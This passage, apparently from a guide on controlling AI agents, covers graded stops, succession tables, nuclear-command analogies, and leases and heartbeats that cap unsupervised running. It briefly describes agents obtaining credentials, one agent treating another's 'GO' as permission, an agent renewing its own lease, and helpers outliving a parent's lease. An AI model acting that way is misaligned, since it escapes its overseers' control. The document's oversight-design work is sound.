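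One answer is to allow partial stops as well as complete ones. The hospital could block its agent from changing records but let it keep forwarding results. The city could put its traffic lights on a fixed timetable, and the grid's engineers could take over the controls and use the agent only for advice. Anyone might then be allowed to order the mildest stop, while only a specialist on duty could order a complete one. This works only if the fallbacks are ready, which means that somebody has already loaded the timetable and the engineers still know how to run the grid by hand.

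With graded stops, an operator who starts with the mildest measure and waits to see whether it works can also run out of time to prevent harm before reaching the strongest. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that could close the well in several ways. The second volume of the inquiry records that the crew closed one valve at 9:43 p.m. and had closed another by 9:47. The strongest device, which cuts through the drill pipe and seals the well, came last in Transocean's procedure, and investigators found no evidence that the crew used it at the time. It might not have sealed the well even if they had.

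The written procedure should state when to skip the milder stops. If the damage will become irreversible within minutes, the person on duty should go straight to the strongest stop that has a fallback. If it won't become irreversible until morning, they can pause the agent and investigate.

### Why people leave their authority unused

Many people who have the right to stop dangerous work don't expect to use it. The RAD Group, a consulting firm, polled 2,600 workers in 14 countries. According to the magazine Safety+Health, nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. NASP's *60% of Safety Risks Go Unreported* describes the firm's finding differently. It reports that people speak up about 39% of the time when they see a risk, although 97% feel they have the authority.

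A share of workers isn't the same as a share of occasions, so at least one of these accounts is imprecise. Self-reports are also weaker evidence than a count of the stops people order, and a consulting firm has a commercial interest in the problem. But even if the true rate were double the 39%, a lone witness would stay silent roughly one time in five.

More witnesses should make it more likely that someone speaks up, but they influence one another, which can weaken the effect. If five people saw the same danger and each had a 39% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92%. IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* connects disappointing results from stop-work policies with the tendency of people in a group to leave action to someone else. Joseph Keith, who monitored the well on the Deepwater Horizon, worried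 that the crew was moving too much drilling mud between tanks for him to measure the volumes correctly. He testified that somebody on the rig should have issued a stop-work order, and explained that he hadn't done so himself because he "just didn't think of it at the time".

Other people think of stopping work but are afraid to. Engler (2017), in *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02*, describes a 2012 explosion that killed workers on a Gulf platform. Just before the welding began, one worker asked the others whether they smelled gas. Investigators found no evidence that anyone replied or suspended the work. Several employees told the investigators that they feared for their jobs and might be sent home if they kept complaining. Engler, a member of the US Chemical Safety Board writing in a personal capacity, argued that offshore workers who suffer retaliation have no effective remedy.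 The explosion came before the 2013 rules, so it doesn't test them, but it suggests that a promise of "no reprisals" does little to protect workers who can't enforce it.

In the survey behind EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention*, 19.8% of respondents said that one reason they didn't intervene was that they doubted it would achieve anything. Their doubt had some basis, since people carried on with the unsafe behaviour after 20.7% of interventions. Software is easier to stop in this respect, because a support worker with a pause button doesn't have to persuade anyone before the agent stops.

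Cost pressure and deference are hard to separate, because the people who worry about cost often give the orders. In October 2020 Pleasant was working on another Transocean vessel, the Deepwater Asgard, as a hurricane approached. According to WWL-TV, his lawsuit alleges that the captain halted preparations to detach from the well until he could call managers on shore, who then ordered the ship to stay attached. Pleasant and others "strongly disagreed" but felt they had to obey. The storm nearly broke the pipe joining the ship to the well before the crew disconnected, but nobody was hurt. Transocean replied that the forecast had changed drastically in the last day and a half. A person familiar with the well owner's operations denied that its officials had taken part in the call.

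These are allegations, but they describe a risk that the 2013 rules don't remove. Even if a company gives the person on site final authority, that person may still telephone head office before deciding. A manager who wants an agent to finish its job overnight could put the same pressure on an engineer, perhaps without meaning to.

People also hold back when they aren't sure what their authority covers. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* says that after BP reorganised its engineering staff in early 2010, the leader of the team drilling the well asked his supervisor, "What is my authority?" An article from ASSP, a society of safety professionals, distinguishes the legal right to stop work from the feeling that it is socially permissible, and argues that ambiguity especially damages that feeling. A company that reorganises should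 therefore reissue its list of who may stop what on the same day.

Some people will take the blame but have no real control. The master of the Deepwater Horizon was in charge in an emergency, yet Transocean's well-control manual gave him no defined part in an emergency disconnect, and he depended on the drillers to know what the well was doing. The overseer of a fast agent can be in a similar position. Security Management's *The Authority Gap* argues that a human who reviews the work of an agent handling thousands of data points a second becomes a rubber stamp. The article is one practitioner's opinion, without data, but the incentive it describes is plausible. An overseer who can't check the work has no grounds for objecting to any particular step, so the easiest course is to approve everything. The company should either let that overseer stop the agent without giving a reason or not hold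 them responsible for what it does.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites focus-group research which found that assertiveness training and stop-work policies don't necessarily address the most common influences on decisions to stop work. A company can change some of those influences directly. It can require the engineer to stop the system once a stated limit is passed, so that the engineer doesn't have to choose whether to annoy anyone. It can also charge the cost of mistaken stops to a central budget instead of to the team that ordered them.

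### An authority table for the database agent

The company with the overnight database job could put its decisions on one page. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Role | Stops permitted | Restart rights | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Pause | None | Gives their name and what they saw; needs no proof or permission |
| Engineer on duty | Pause, revoke credentials, terminate, disconnect | None | Must revoke credentials if the agent deletes more than 500 records in ten minutes |
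| Data manager, who ordered the job | Pause, revoke credentials, terminate | None, but may request a restart | Cannot cancel anyone else's stop |
| Operations manager | All stops, including rolling back the data | Sole restart authority | Must establish the cause first and record the decision in writing |
| Chief executive | All stops except rolling back the data | None | May transfer restart authority to another person, in writing, but may not order its holder to use it |
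| The agent and any other software | May pause or terminate the agent | None | Cannot lift a pause or approve a restart on a person's behalf |

The data manager may not restart the system because they want the job finished. For the same reason, the decision should be kept away from a task supervisor on an oil platform. The limit on the chief executive protects the operations manager from a telephone call like the one alleged on the Deepwater Asgard. Only the operations manager may roll back the data, because restoring an old copy can wipe out changes customers have made since. The last row is there because one of OpenAI's agents accepted a "GO" from another agent as permission to continue.

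When the alert arrives at 3:10 a.m., the engineer on duty checks the deletion count and finds it far above 500. They revoke the agent's credentials and terminate it without calling anyone. If the alert is false, the company loses one night of cleanup work. The operations manager reads the engineer's note at nine, finds that the agent was treating old customers as duplicates, and restarts it that afternoon with its permission to delete removed.

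Nobody at this company can restart the agent while the operations manager is asleep, but the restart can wait until the manager wakes up. A hospital that relied on its agent for urgent test results would need someone with restart authority on every shift, and someone to take over if that person fell ill.

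## Who is next in line: successors and powers delegated in advance

Suppose the person who may restart the hospital's agent collapses during a night shift. Someone has already stopped the agent, laboratory staff are telephoning urgent results to the wards, and a colleague in the next room knows how to restart it. If the hospital has named that colleague as successor, she can take over as soon as someone finds the person who collapsed. Otherwise, she must either act without authority or wake managers until one agrees to decide.

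The hospital can prepare for the absence of the agent's usual overseers through succession and predelegation. Succession is a fixed order in which authority passes to others when its holder is absent. Predelegation is authority that the holder gives in advance, for use only if stated conditions arise. A successor takes over a role, whereas someone with a predelegated power keeps their own job and temporarily gains one extra power. For example, a hospital predelegates the power to stop the agent when it tells its laboratory manager, "you may shut the agent down if nobody from systems answers within ten minutes."

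### What a written succession contains

The US government requires its departments to plan for when their leaders are absent. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) separates the order of succession, which lists who takes over a job, from the delegation of authority, which states what the successor may do.

Each order of succession must list at least three successors, by position rather than name, so that it still works after someone resigns. Delegations may have to name individuals where a power requires particular training. For an operator of AI agents, "the engineer on duty" is a better entry than a person's name, but only if everyone who fills that post can stop the agents.

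People need to know when authority passes to a successor as well as who the successor is. The directive requires criteria for activating the succession and a procedure for notifying the people affected. The delegation must state which powers pass, with any exceptions, whether the successor may delegate them further, how long they last, and what ends them. Organisations must keep these documents at every alternate site and notify in writing the officials who might assume authority. The conditions for ending the delegation are easy to forget, and without them a deputy may keep giving orders after the manager returns from hospital.

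FEMA also wants at least one successor to the head of a major department to work in a different place from the head. This helps because people in the same place may depend on the same phone network. If each of four people has a 30% chance of missing an urgent call, independently of the others, about 0.8% of calls will reach none of them. If they share a network that is down 2% of the time, that figure rises to about 2.8%, and adding a fifth person on the same network would lower it only to about 2.2%.

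FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) is companion guidance meant to suit any organisation. An operator can copy the structure but would have to act faster. The directive's sample appointment letter gives emergency staff 12 hours to get essential functions working, which is too slow for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

### Always and never

Governments have thought hardest about succession for nuclear weapons, where a leader's death could leave an arsenal useless or in the wrong hands. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) explained the underlying problem, which he calls the always/never dilemma, to a US Senate committee. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thinks a first strike could disable them has a reason to strike. They must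 also never go off by accident or be used without authority.

Measures that keep a nuclear arsenal usable after its leaders are killed tend to weaken the safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch, and vice versa. If the president lets more commanders launch, an enemy can't prevent a launch by killing a few people, but a confused or disobedient commander becomes more dangerous. Feaver doubts that there is a single best balance. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* calls systems that keep control at the top "assertive" and those that spread it "delegative", and points out that a state may shift from one to the other during a crisis.

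Much of this stems from fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Paul Bracken argued in his 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* that the president acted less as a trigger than as a safety catch that kept other people's triggers from firing. On that view, killing the president might free others to fire the weapons instead of stopping them.

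Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worried about what leaders would do to avoid decapitation. They could launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, but Blair feared that a fault in the warning system could then start a war (National Security Archive, 2019). The archive adds that the Pentagon classified one of his studies so highly that nobody has been able to find it.

### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

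President Dwight Eisenhower delegated in advance the authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the declassified record begins in the mid-1950s with permission to use them in the air defence of the United States. Broader instructions later covered the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others.

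These commanders could act if there was no time or no way to consult the president and an enemy had launched a major attack on the country or on large US forces abroad. Minor clashes did not count. The authority was "effective only until it is possible" to reach the president or whoever was empowered to act in the president's place. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* summarises an earlier draft, which limited commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

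This is a careful delegation by FEMA's later standards, because it specifies the posts, a trigger, limits and an end. Eisenhower edited the drafts himself. He worried that someone might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and said that delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out".

Critics pointed out that the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet-led tank forces had overrun US troops in West Germany. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that word would leak to allies, who might then restrict the weapons or expel US forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and that they would have to certify that they had not shown them to anyone. The political scientist Peter Roman later called the policy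 "Ike's Hair Trigger" and asked why civilian leaders had willingly given up so much control.

Presidents may have predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons because they thought the alternative was worse. According to the National Security Archive, they did so partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange, and they accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that versions of the arrangement had lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and he called on the president to revoke it.

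### Locks and the people who hold the codes

A government can also fit weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Feaver told the senators that the United States fitted them later in the Cold War to weapons stationed near possible battlefields, where a thief or a rogue unit might try to use one.

A lock on a weapon restrains only people who lack the code. Blair pointed out that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack, without getting any from their presidents. In such a system, the lock can stop a lone crew from launching an attack but can't stop the general staff.

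Strict control has another weakness, which Feaver calls the "paradox of control". Subordinates find ways around restrictions that might prevent them from doing their jobs, and their superiors may not know. If an engineer needs three approvals to stop an agent at night, somebody will eventually leave a login where a colleague can find it, and the company's authority table will no longer show who can stop what.

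### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps one missile submarine on patrol at all times, and the system has no PALs. Gower (2019), a former senior defence ministry official who was responsible for the arrangement, describes it in *United Kingdom*. Only the prime minister may order a launch, but in a crisis the prime minister may nominate nuclear deputies to make that decision if he or she dies.

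If an attack has killed the deputies and destroyed the means of sending an order, the submarine's commander opens a letter from the prime minister. Each prime minister writes one to every commander soon after taking office, and nobody else knows the instructions in it. Gower argues that this uncertainty deters attack, since an enemy can't rule out retaliation whatever the letter contains.

The hard part is knowing when to open it. The commander can listen for broadcasts but can't radio home to ask without giving away the submarine's position. British planners worried about how the commander could "persuade himself that an attack had happened" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2007). The official answer is a long series of checks, whose details are secret. The missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, so the commander has time to be slow.

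Secrecy also means that hardly anyone can check the instructions in advance. This matters because a commander who finds the letter ambiguous will have nobody left to ask. tompashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence answered a freedom-of-information request by saying it held no information on the options for the letters. Gower writes that Cabinet Office staff brief each prime minister on the options, so another department may hold the briefing material.

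### Perimeter and the North Korean law

The Soviet Union handed most of the job to machines. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, dates from the 1970s, and Blair reconstructed it from interviews with people who had designed and operated it. It worked in stages:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sent a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message included part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and it allowed the bunker to operate on its own.
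2. Sensors there checked for two things, a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both were present, the equipment composed a launch order. A small team carried out some mechanical steps.
4. The order went to special rockets, which took off and broadcast it to nuclear missiles across the country during a flight of about 30 minutes. The missiles could then launch without their own crews.

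The general staff therefore had to act before it was lost, and silence alone would not start a war. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was unknowable but rose in a crisis, which is when the general staff would switch the system on. RAND lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. Feaver told the Senate that every generation of strategic leaders had understood that removing humans from the launch sequence altogether would be foolhardy. Perimeter narrowly avoids this by keeping a small team in the sequence, though it is unclear how much they could do besides follow the procedure.

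North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. It also requires a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the second provision was new.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares this automatic model with the alternatives and explains why a dictator might prefer it. Naming a line of successors would keep in charge a political leader who could end the war, but an heir could become a rival and might choose survival over retaliation. If Kim delegated authority to generals in advance, the forces could respond quickly, but officers lower down might misread the situation, and Kim has replaced senior officers exceptionally often. A hybrid would let front-line units use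 short-range weapons under stated conditions while Kim kept control of the long-range ones.

The automatic model doesn't require naming an heir, but it makes Kim a single point of failure. If he doubts that the plan would work during a war, he will be tempted to fire early. The trigger is also vague, since a command system "in danger" could mean a bombed bunker or a cut cable. The law also requires an appointed command organisation to assist Kim from decision to execution, and 38 North couldn't tell how its members would fit into a strike that is supposed to be automatic. Analysts in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegation by Kim to lower commanders in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

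Kim's personal control has grown since then. Cole (2026) says in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the revised constitution that appeared online in November 2026 expands it further. Han (2026) estimates the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*.

### The afternoon of 30 March 1981

No country has had to use these plans after a decapitating attack, so most of the nuclear record covers how they were designed and what people worried might go wrong. The shooting of Ronald Reagan is about the closest thing to a real test, and the response went badly even though the facts were clear.

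John Hinckley shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Surgeons operated on Reagan under general anaesthetic. The vice-president, George H. W. Bush, was on a plane in Texas without a secure voice link. The Constitution allowed Reagan to transfer power in writing. It also allowed Bush and a majority of the cabinet to declare him unable to serve. White House aides had the papers ready, but nobody signed them. FBI agents had collected Reagan's clothes as evidence, along with the card he carried to authenticate a nuclear order.

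Secretary of State Alexander Haig went to the press room and announced, "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House", pending Bush's return. He described the secretary of state as next after the vice-president, but by law the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate come first. Military orders went separately through Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. Haig told reporters that no alert measures were necessary, although Weinberger had already raised the readiness of some bomber crews.

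Haig was probably trying to reassure the public when he misstated the order of succession, though critics mocked him for years as a man grabbing power. Whatever his motive, a foreign government watching television would have had trouble working out who could give orders. Nobody doubted that the president was unconscious, but the transfer of power did not happen because it depended on colleagues declaring him unable to serve, and they were reluctant to do that to someone who might recover within hours.

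### Why stopping an agent is different

Nuclear planners guard mainly against an unauthorised act, and they accept elaborate checks because no number of properly ordered launches could make up for one mistaken launch. A chain of command for stopping an AI system is meant mainly to prevent inaction, because the agent is already running and the harm continues if nobody acts.

An operator can predelegate stops far more widely than any president could safely predelegate launches, because the benefit of an extra deputy can outweigh the cost of the needless stops they cause. At the earlier figures of $500 for a mistaken stop and $500,000 for a missed one, a new deputy who causes 20 needless stops a year and prevents one missed stop every ten years would cost $10,000 a year and save an average of $50,000.

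Stopping an AI agent can also require weaker evidence that the overseer is absent than using nuclear weapons does. Perimeter needed both silence and explosions, and a British commander must work through many checks. For an agent that is deleting records, an alert and five minutes without a reply are enough. If the overseer was only briefly away, the company has lost a little work. Feaver warns that a nuclear arsenal must not "fail impotent", meaning become unusable when its owners need it, but for most agents that is what the operator wants when something goes wrong.

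Restarting an agent, rolling back its data, or completely stopping one that people depend on is more like a nuclear launch, so the operator should take similar precautions. Few people should hold these powers, they should need stronger proof that the usual holder is absent, and their authority should end as soon as that person returns. 38 North's hybrid is a good template because it gives the less consequential powers to the people closest to events and keeps the rest with top leaders.

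### What carries over

**False evidence of absence.** A deputy who hears nothing may conclude that the overseer is asleep when they are busy fixing the problem. An intruder, or an agent with credentials like those that OpenAI's agents obtained on 19 July, could also cause the silence by blocking alerts, cutting the overseer out of the chain of command. That is a reason to let a deputy stop the system, but not restart it, on silence alone. It is at least as dangerous to assume that an absent overseer is present, which can happen when someone taps "acknowledge" and falls asleep again. Authority should therefore pass to the next in line if no one has made a decision, even if someone has answered.

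Haig and Weinberger disagreed in part because the presidency and the military followed different lines of succession. Companies create the same problem when their security and product teams keep separate lists of successors. Separate lists do little damage if they only add people who may stop the agent, but if each names a different person who may restart it, both people can honestly believe they are in charge. Restart authority therefore needs a single list and a single place where staff can see who currently holds it.

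A company gains nothing by keeping its delegations secret. An engineer who receives a midnight order from a deputy they have never heard of will sensibly stop to check, which uses up the time available to prevent harm. Eisenhower had diplomatic reasons for keeping his delegations of nuclear authority secret, and secrecy may even strengthen a deterrent. Despite the secrecy, he wanted the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders and make sure that they were of "one mind" about the instructions. The people who must obey a successor at a company should have the same conversation and practise taking orders from that person.

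38 North argues that anyone in a nuclear line of succession would need a deep understanding of the forces beforehand. In companies, too, the successor is often less informed, whether a junior engineer new to the system or an executive who hasn't seen a log in years. Seniority doesn't solve this, as OpenAI's leaders found after they resumed tests in July. A successor knows enough to stop the agent if they have a short handover note covering what it is doing, what it can destroy, how to stop it, and what has already gone wrong that week. They may still know too little to restart it, and can leave that to someone who knows enough.

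### A succession for the hospital

Only certain people at the hospital may fully stop the agent that sends out urgent test results. If they do, the laboratory telephones the results instead. Suppose a misdirected result could cause irreversible harm after 30 minutes. Software takes five minutes to detect the error, and the laboratory needs another five to start telephoning. That leaves 20 minutes to find someone who will decide, which is enough to try four people for five minutes each. The times and roles in the table are illustrative.

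| Step | Who | When authority begins | Powers | When authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty systems manager, on site | Start of the shift | Full stop; restart | After handover to the next shift |
| 2 | On-call systems manager, in another town | 5 minutes after the alert | Full stop; restart only if someone has confirmed that the duty manager is absent | When the duty manager takes over again, or the shift ends |
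| 3 | Laboratory shift leader | 10 minutes after the alert, if nobody has decided | Full stop | When a systems manager closes the alert |
| 4 | Hospital night manager | 15 minutes after the alert, if nobody has decided | Full stop, which they must order unless someone has shown the alert to be false | When a systems manager closes the alert |

To decide, a person must either order a stop or write down why the agent should continue. Saying "I'm looking into it" doesn't count as a decision. The on-call manager may stop the agent even if the duty manager has written down a reason to continue.

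When the next person on the list gains authority to stop the system, those before them keep it, so a manager wrongly thought absent can still act. Only one person at a time has authority to restart the system. That authority passes to the next person only if someone has spoken to the duty manager or found them unable to work, or if two people have tried to reach the manager by different routes for 30 minutes and failed.

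If one person orders the agent to stop and another orders it to continue, it stops, whatever their ranks, and stays stopped until the holder of restart authority has spoken to the person who stopped it. If two people order different kinds of stop, the milder one applies until the laboratory confirms that it is telephoning results, and then the stronger one applies. If two people claim the right to restart the agent, it stays off until they resolve the dispute. All orders go through a system that checks the sender's identity, because another agent could send a message that looks official.

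In one possible failure, the agent starts sending results to the wrong doctors at 2:00 a.m. An alert goes out at 2:05 to the duty manager, who is in a basement with no signal. At 2:10 the on-call manager gains authority to stop the agent. She wakes, reads the alert and orders a full stop at 2:14. By 2:19, laboratory staff are phoning results to doctors.

At 2:21 the duty manager comes upstairs and recognises the patients' names as invented ones that a colleague loaded that afternoon for a training session. He orders the agent to carry on, but the stop remains in force, so he calls the on-call manager. Together they check that no real patient is affected. The duty manager still holds restart authority because nobody had confirmed that he was absent. He logs the reason and restarts the agent at 2:40, after the mistake has led to 21 minutes of telephone calls for the laboratory.

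If a porter had instead found him unconscious in the basement, restart authority would have passed to the on-call manager until he was fit to take it back or the shift ended. If none of the four people had responded by 2:25, the hospital would have run out of successors with five minutes left, and only a rule that needed no human response could have stopped the agent in time.

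## Permissions that run out unless a person renews them

Each of the four people in the hospital's succession had to do something before the agent would stop. An operator can instead give the agent a lease, a permission that ends at a set time unless a person renews it. The agent then stops when the lease runs out, even if both the monitoring software and the people miss a problem or nobody answers an alert.

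### How the law treats an absent principal

The law applied this idea to people long before computers existed. An agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, for example by selling the principal's house. Under the common law of England and the United States, the agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies or loses mental capacity, even if nobody revokes it. One reason is that a principal who has lost capacity can no longer check on the agent or dismiss them.

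The rule caused trouble for people who wanted help with their money in old age. A woman could sign a power of attorney so that her son could pay her bills, but it would lapse when dementia left her unable to pay them herself. Legislatures therefore created durable powers of attorney, which remain valid after the person who signed them loses mental capacity but end when that person dies. Virginia passed an early law in the 1950s, other states followed, and England did so in 1985. Many US states now treat a power of attorney as durable unless the document says otherwise.

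Usually, nobody has decided that an AI agent's permissions should last. Its password keeps working until somebody cancels it, even if the person who deployed the agent is gone. The operator should decide which permissions continue in that person's absence. An agent that tidies a customer database can lose its permissions overnight with little harm. A hospital's agent may need to keep sending urgent results when the systems manager falls ill, so its permissions should continue, with a successor ready to supervise it.

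According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice of the principal's death or incapacity. This gap matters more for software because an AI agent may have no way of finding out that its overseer has died, while a son acting for his mother will probably hear of her death. A fixed end time avoids the problem because the authority expires whether or not the agent hears the news.

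### Leases between computers

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) dealt with a similar problem among computers that share files. A workstation kept its own copy of a file to avoid fetching it from a central server each time. The server had to get the workstation's approval before letting anyone change the original. If the workstation crashed, that approval would never come. With a ten-second lease, the server waited for the lease to run out and then made the change.

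The server didn't have to determine whether the workstation had crashed, lost its connection or slowed down. Gray and Cheriton stressed the value of being able "to draw conclusions after a passage of time", even without communication. A lease gives an operator the same benefit, because it ends on time whether the overseer is asleep, in hospital or on a plane.

Short leases add very little work for the computers. In Gray and Cheriton's model, based on data from a real system, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep the copies consistent to a tenth of the number needed with no lease. The total load on the server was within 5% of the load with a lease that never ended. But software renewed all those leases, and a person can't approve an agent every ten seconds. Operators therefore tend to need two layers, with short permissions that software renews and a longer one above them that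 only a person can renew.

### Credentials that expire

Short-lived permissions are usually credentials with an end time. Amazon's cloud service, for example, can issue temporary credentials that last an hour by default. If an attacker copies one, the copy expires when the original does. Expiry also helps where cancellation is unreliable. Many systems check only a credential's signature and end time, without checking with the issuer whether it has been cancelled, so a credential that the operator cancels at 3:10 may work until it expires at 4:00.

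An expiring credential doesn't prove that anyone is supervising the agent. Under OAuth, a common method of giving a program access to an account, the program often holds a second, longer-lived credential that it can use to get new ones. This saves people from logging in every hour, but it also lets an agent whose credentials last an hour run for months after its overseer has left the company.

The human lease has to control that renewal. In the database job, the system that issues credentials would first check whether a person had renewed the agent's lease, and would issue no credential that outlasted the lease. Otherwise, an agent whose lease ends at 2:00 could collect a one-hour credential at 1:59 and keep working until 2:59. The agent must not be able to change the lease records or use the account of anyone who renews leases. An agent that found the right stored password, as OpenAI's agents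 might have on 19 July, could renew its own lease.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that one machine sends to another every few seconds to show that it is still working. An operator can have its monitoring system send heartbeats to the gateway through which the agent reaches other systems. If the heartbeats stop, the gateway blocks the agent. This cuts the agent off soon after its monitoring fails, whereas a four-hour lease could leave it running for hours.

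The difficulty is deciding how long a gateway should wait for a missing signal before it blocks the agent. Suppose the monitoring system sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the gateway blocked the agent after one missed heartbeat, it would make that mistake about 86 times a day. If it waited for three in a row, it would make it about once every 116 days. A company with 200 agents would still have nearly two false stops a day. Waiting for a fourth missed heartbeat would reduce these to about one every two months, but the gateway would take ten seconds longer to block an agent when the monitoring system had really failed. Real networks tend to fail in bursts, so the actual figures would be worse, and one outage could stop all 200 agents together.

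Heartbeats can also continue after the person they are supposed to represent has gone. Trains have long had a dead man's control, a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of his legs held the pedal in position, and the train sped up and derailed on a curve. He and six others died. The inquiry found that the pedal could not reliably detect an incapacitated driver.

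A heartbeat from a server is even weaker evidence of a person's presence than weight on a train's dead man's pedal, because the server will send it all night to an AI agent whose overseer is unconscious. It shows that the oversight system is working, but not that anyone is using it. Many trains now have a vigilance device as well as the pedal, and the driver must respond to it at intervals. To make the same check on an AI agent's overseer, the operator needs a lease that a person must renew.

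### The longest an agent can run alone

A lease puts a limit on how long an agent can work after a person last approved it:

longest unsupervised run = lease length + clock error + time to finish actions already under way

The computer that enforces a lease may have a different time on its clock from the one that issued it. Gray and Cheriton pointed out that only some clock errors are dangerous. A leaseholder whose clock runs slow may go on using a lease that has already expired, while one whose clock runs fast just renews too early. For an AI agent, the gateway should keep the time, because agents can lose track of their own deadlines.

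The last term is the easiest to underestimate. If a gateway checks the lease before every command, the agent can finish only its current command after the lease expires. If it checks only at login, the agent may keep working until the session ends, which could be days later.

The operator can use this limit to choose the length of a lease. Suppose the software caps the database agent at 100 deletions a minute, and the company can rebuild 60,000 records. With an eight-hour lease, a minute of clock error and ten minutes to finish the current batch, the agent can run for 491 minutes and delete at most 49,100 records. The company could recover even if the trouble began just after a renewal and nobody noticed. Without the cap, the agent could delete 2,000 records a minute, and even a four-hour lease would let it delete 480,000.

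Leases cannot stop a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, so they work best together with limits on what an agent can do while they last. The calculation also holds only if whoever renews the lease checks what the agent has done. If the overseer renews it without noticing that 49,000 records are gone, the agent keeps its permissions for another eight hours.

### Who has time to renew

Shorter leases leave less time for damage but need more renewals. If 200 agents run around the clock on four-hour leases, each needs six renewals a day, or 1,200 in total. At one minute each, that is 20 hours of work a day, enough to occupy two and a half people full-time on eight-hour shifts. They would soon ask for a button that renews everything at once, or write a script to do it, and the permissions would in effect never expire. Even if they kept renewing each lease by hand, they would probably approve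 most of them without checking.

Gray and Cheriton noticed something similar in software. A workstation could save time later by renewing its leases before they ran out, but an idle workstation would then keep renewing leases for files nobody was using.

The operator can base each agent's lease on the harm it could do and renew the leases of less dangerous agents in groups. The division in this table is invented and assumes that only ten of the 200 agents can do anything irreversible.

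| Agents | Lease | How people renew it | Work per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 that read approved data and write reports | 24 hours | Once a day, in five groups of 30, at five minutes a group | 25 minutes |
| 40 that make reversible changes | 12 hours | Twice a day, in four groups of 10, at five minutes a group | 40 minutes |
| 10 that can do something irreversible | 1 hour | One at a time, during eight working hours only, at one minute each | 80 minutes |

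This takes 2 hours and 25 minutes a day instead of 20 hours, and most of that time goes to the ten agents that could do the worst damage. These agents lose their dangerous permissions at night, so if one of them has to work then, the company needs to pay someone to be awake.

A person who spends five minutes renewing permissions for a group of 30 agents has only ten seconds for each. The screen should list unusual agents first, such as one that has made ten times its normal number of requests, and let the person renew the rest without them. Gray and Cheriton's server renewed leases on widely shared files as a group at regular intervals. When somebody needed to change a file, the server left it out of the next renewal and waited for its lease to expire. An overseer who has doubts about one agent can likewise let its permissions expire without having to prove that anything is wrong.

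A lease can limit how much an agent does or spends instead of how many hours it runs. An agent could have permission to merge 1,000 records or spend $200, then have to ask for more. This suits agents whose pace varies, because they use little of the allowance on a slow night, while a runaway agent reaches the limit in minutes. The company should still set an end time, or an agent with most of its allowance left could resume work weeks later, when nobody remembers approving it.

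A company can also tie renewal to the change of shift. The engineer coming on duty renews the leases of the agents they are about to supervise, and if no engineer turns up, the leases run out. But a renewal should never cancel a stop. If a support worker paused an agent at midnight, an engineer who renews 30 agents' leases at 8 a.m. must not be able to restart the paused agent by accident.

### What outlives an expired permission

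**Helper agents** can go on working after the agent that launched them has stopped. OpenAI offers developers a beta feature that lets one agent launch a tree of subagents with the same tools. If an agent on a four-hour lease can give each helper a fresh four-hour lease, a helper launched just before the agent's lease runs out can work for nearly eight hours after the last human renewal, and a helper of that helper for nearly twelve. Every helper should inherit the parent's end time instead of its lease length. The gateway should also record which agent launched which, so that it can block the whole tree when the parent stops.

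Some helper agents belong to other companies. A purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent to prepare an order, and the expiry of the buyer's lease won't stop the supplier's agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. They argue that controls move further out of the deploying organisation's reach at each step. A buyer that can't stop the supplier's agent can still put an end time on the request and agree with the supplier that nothing will ship after that time without a new confirmation.

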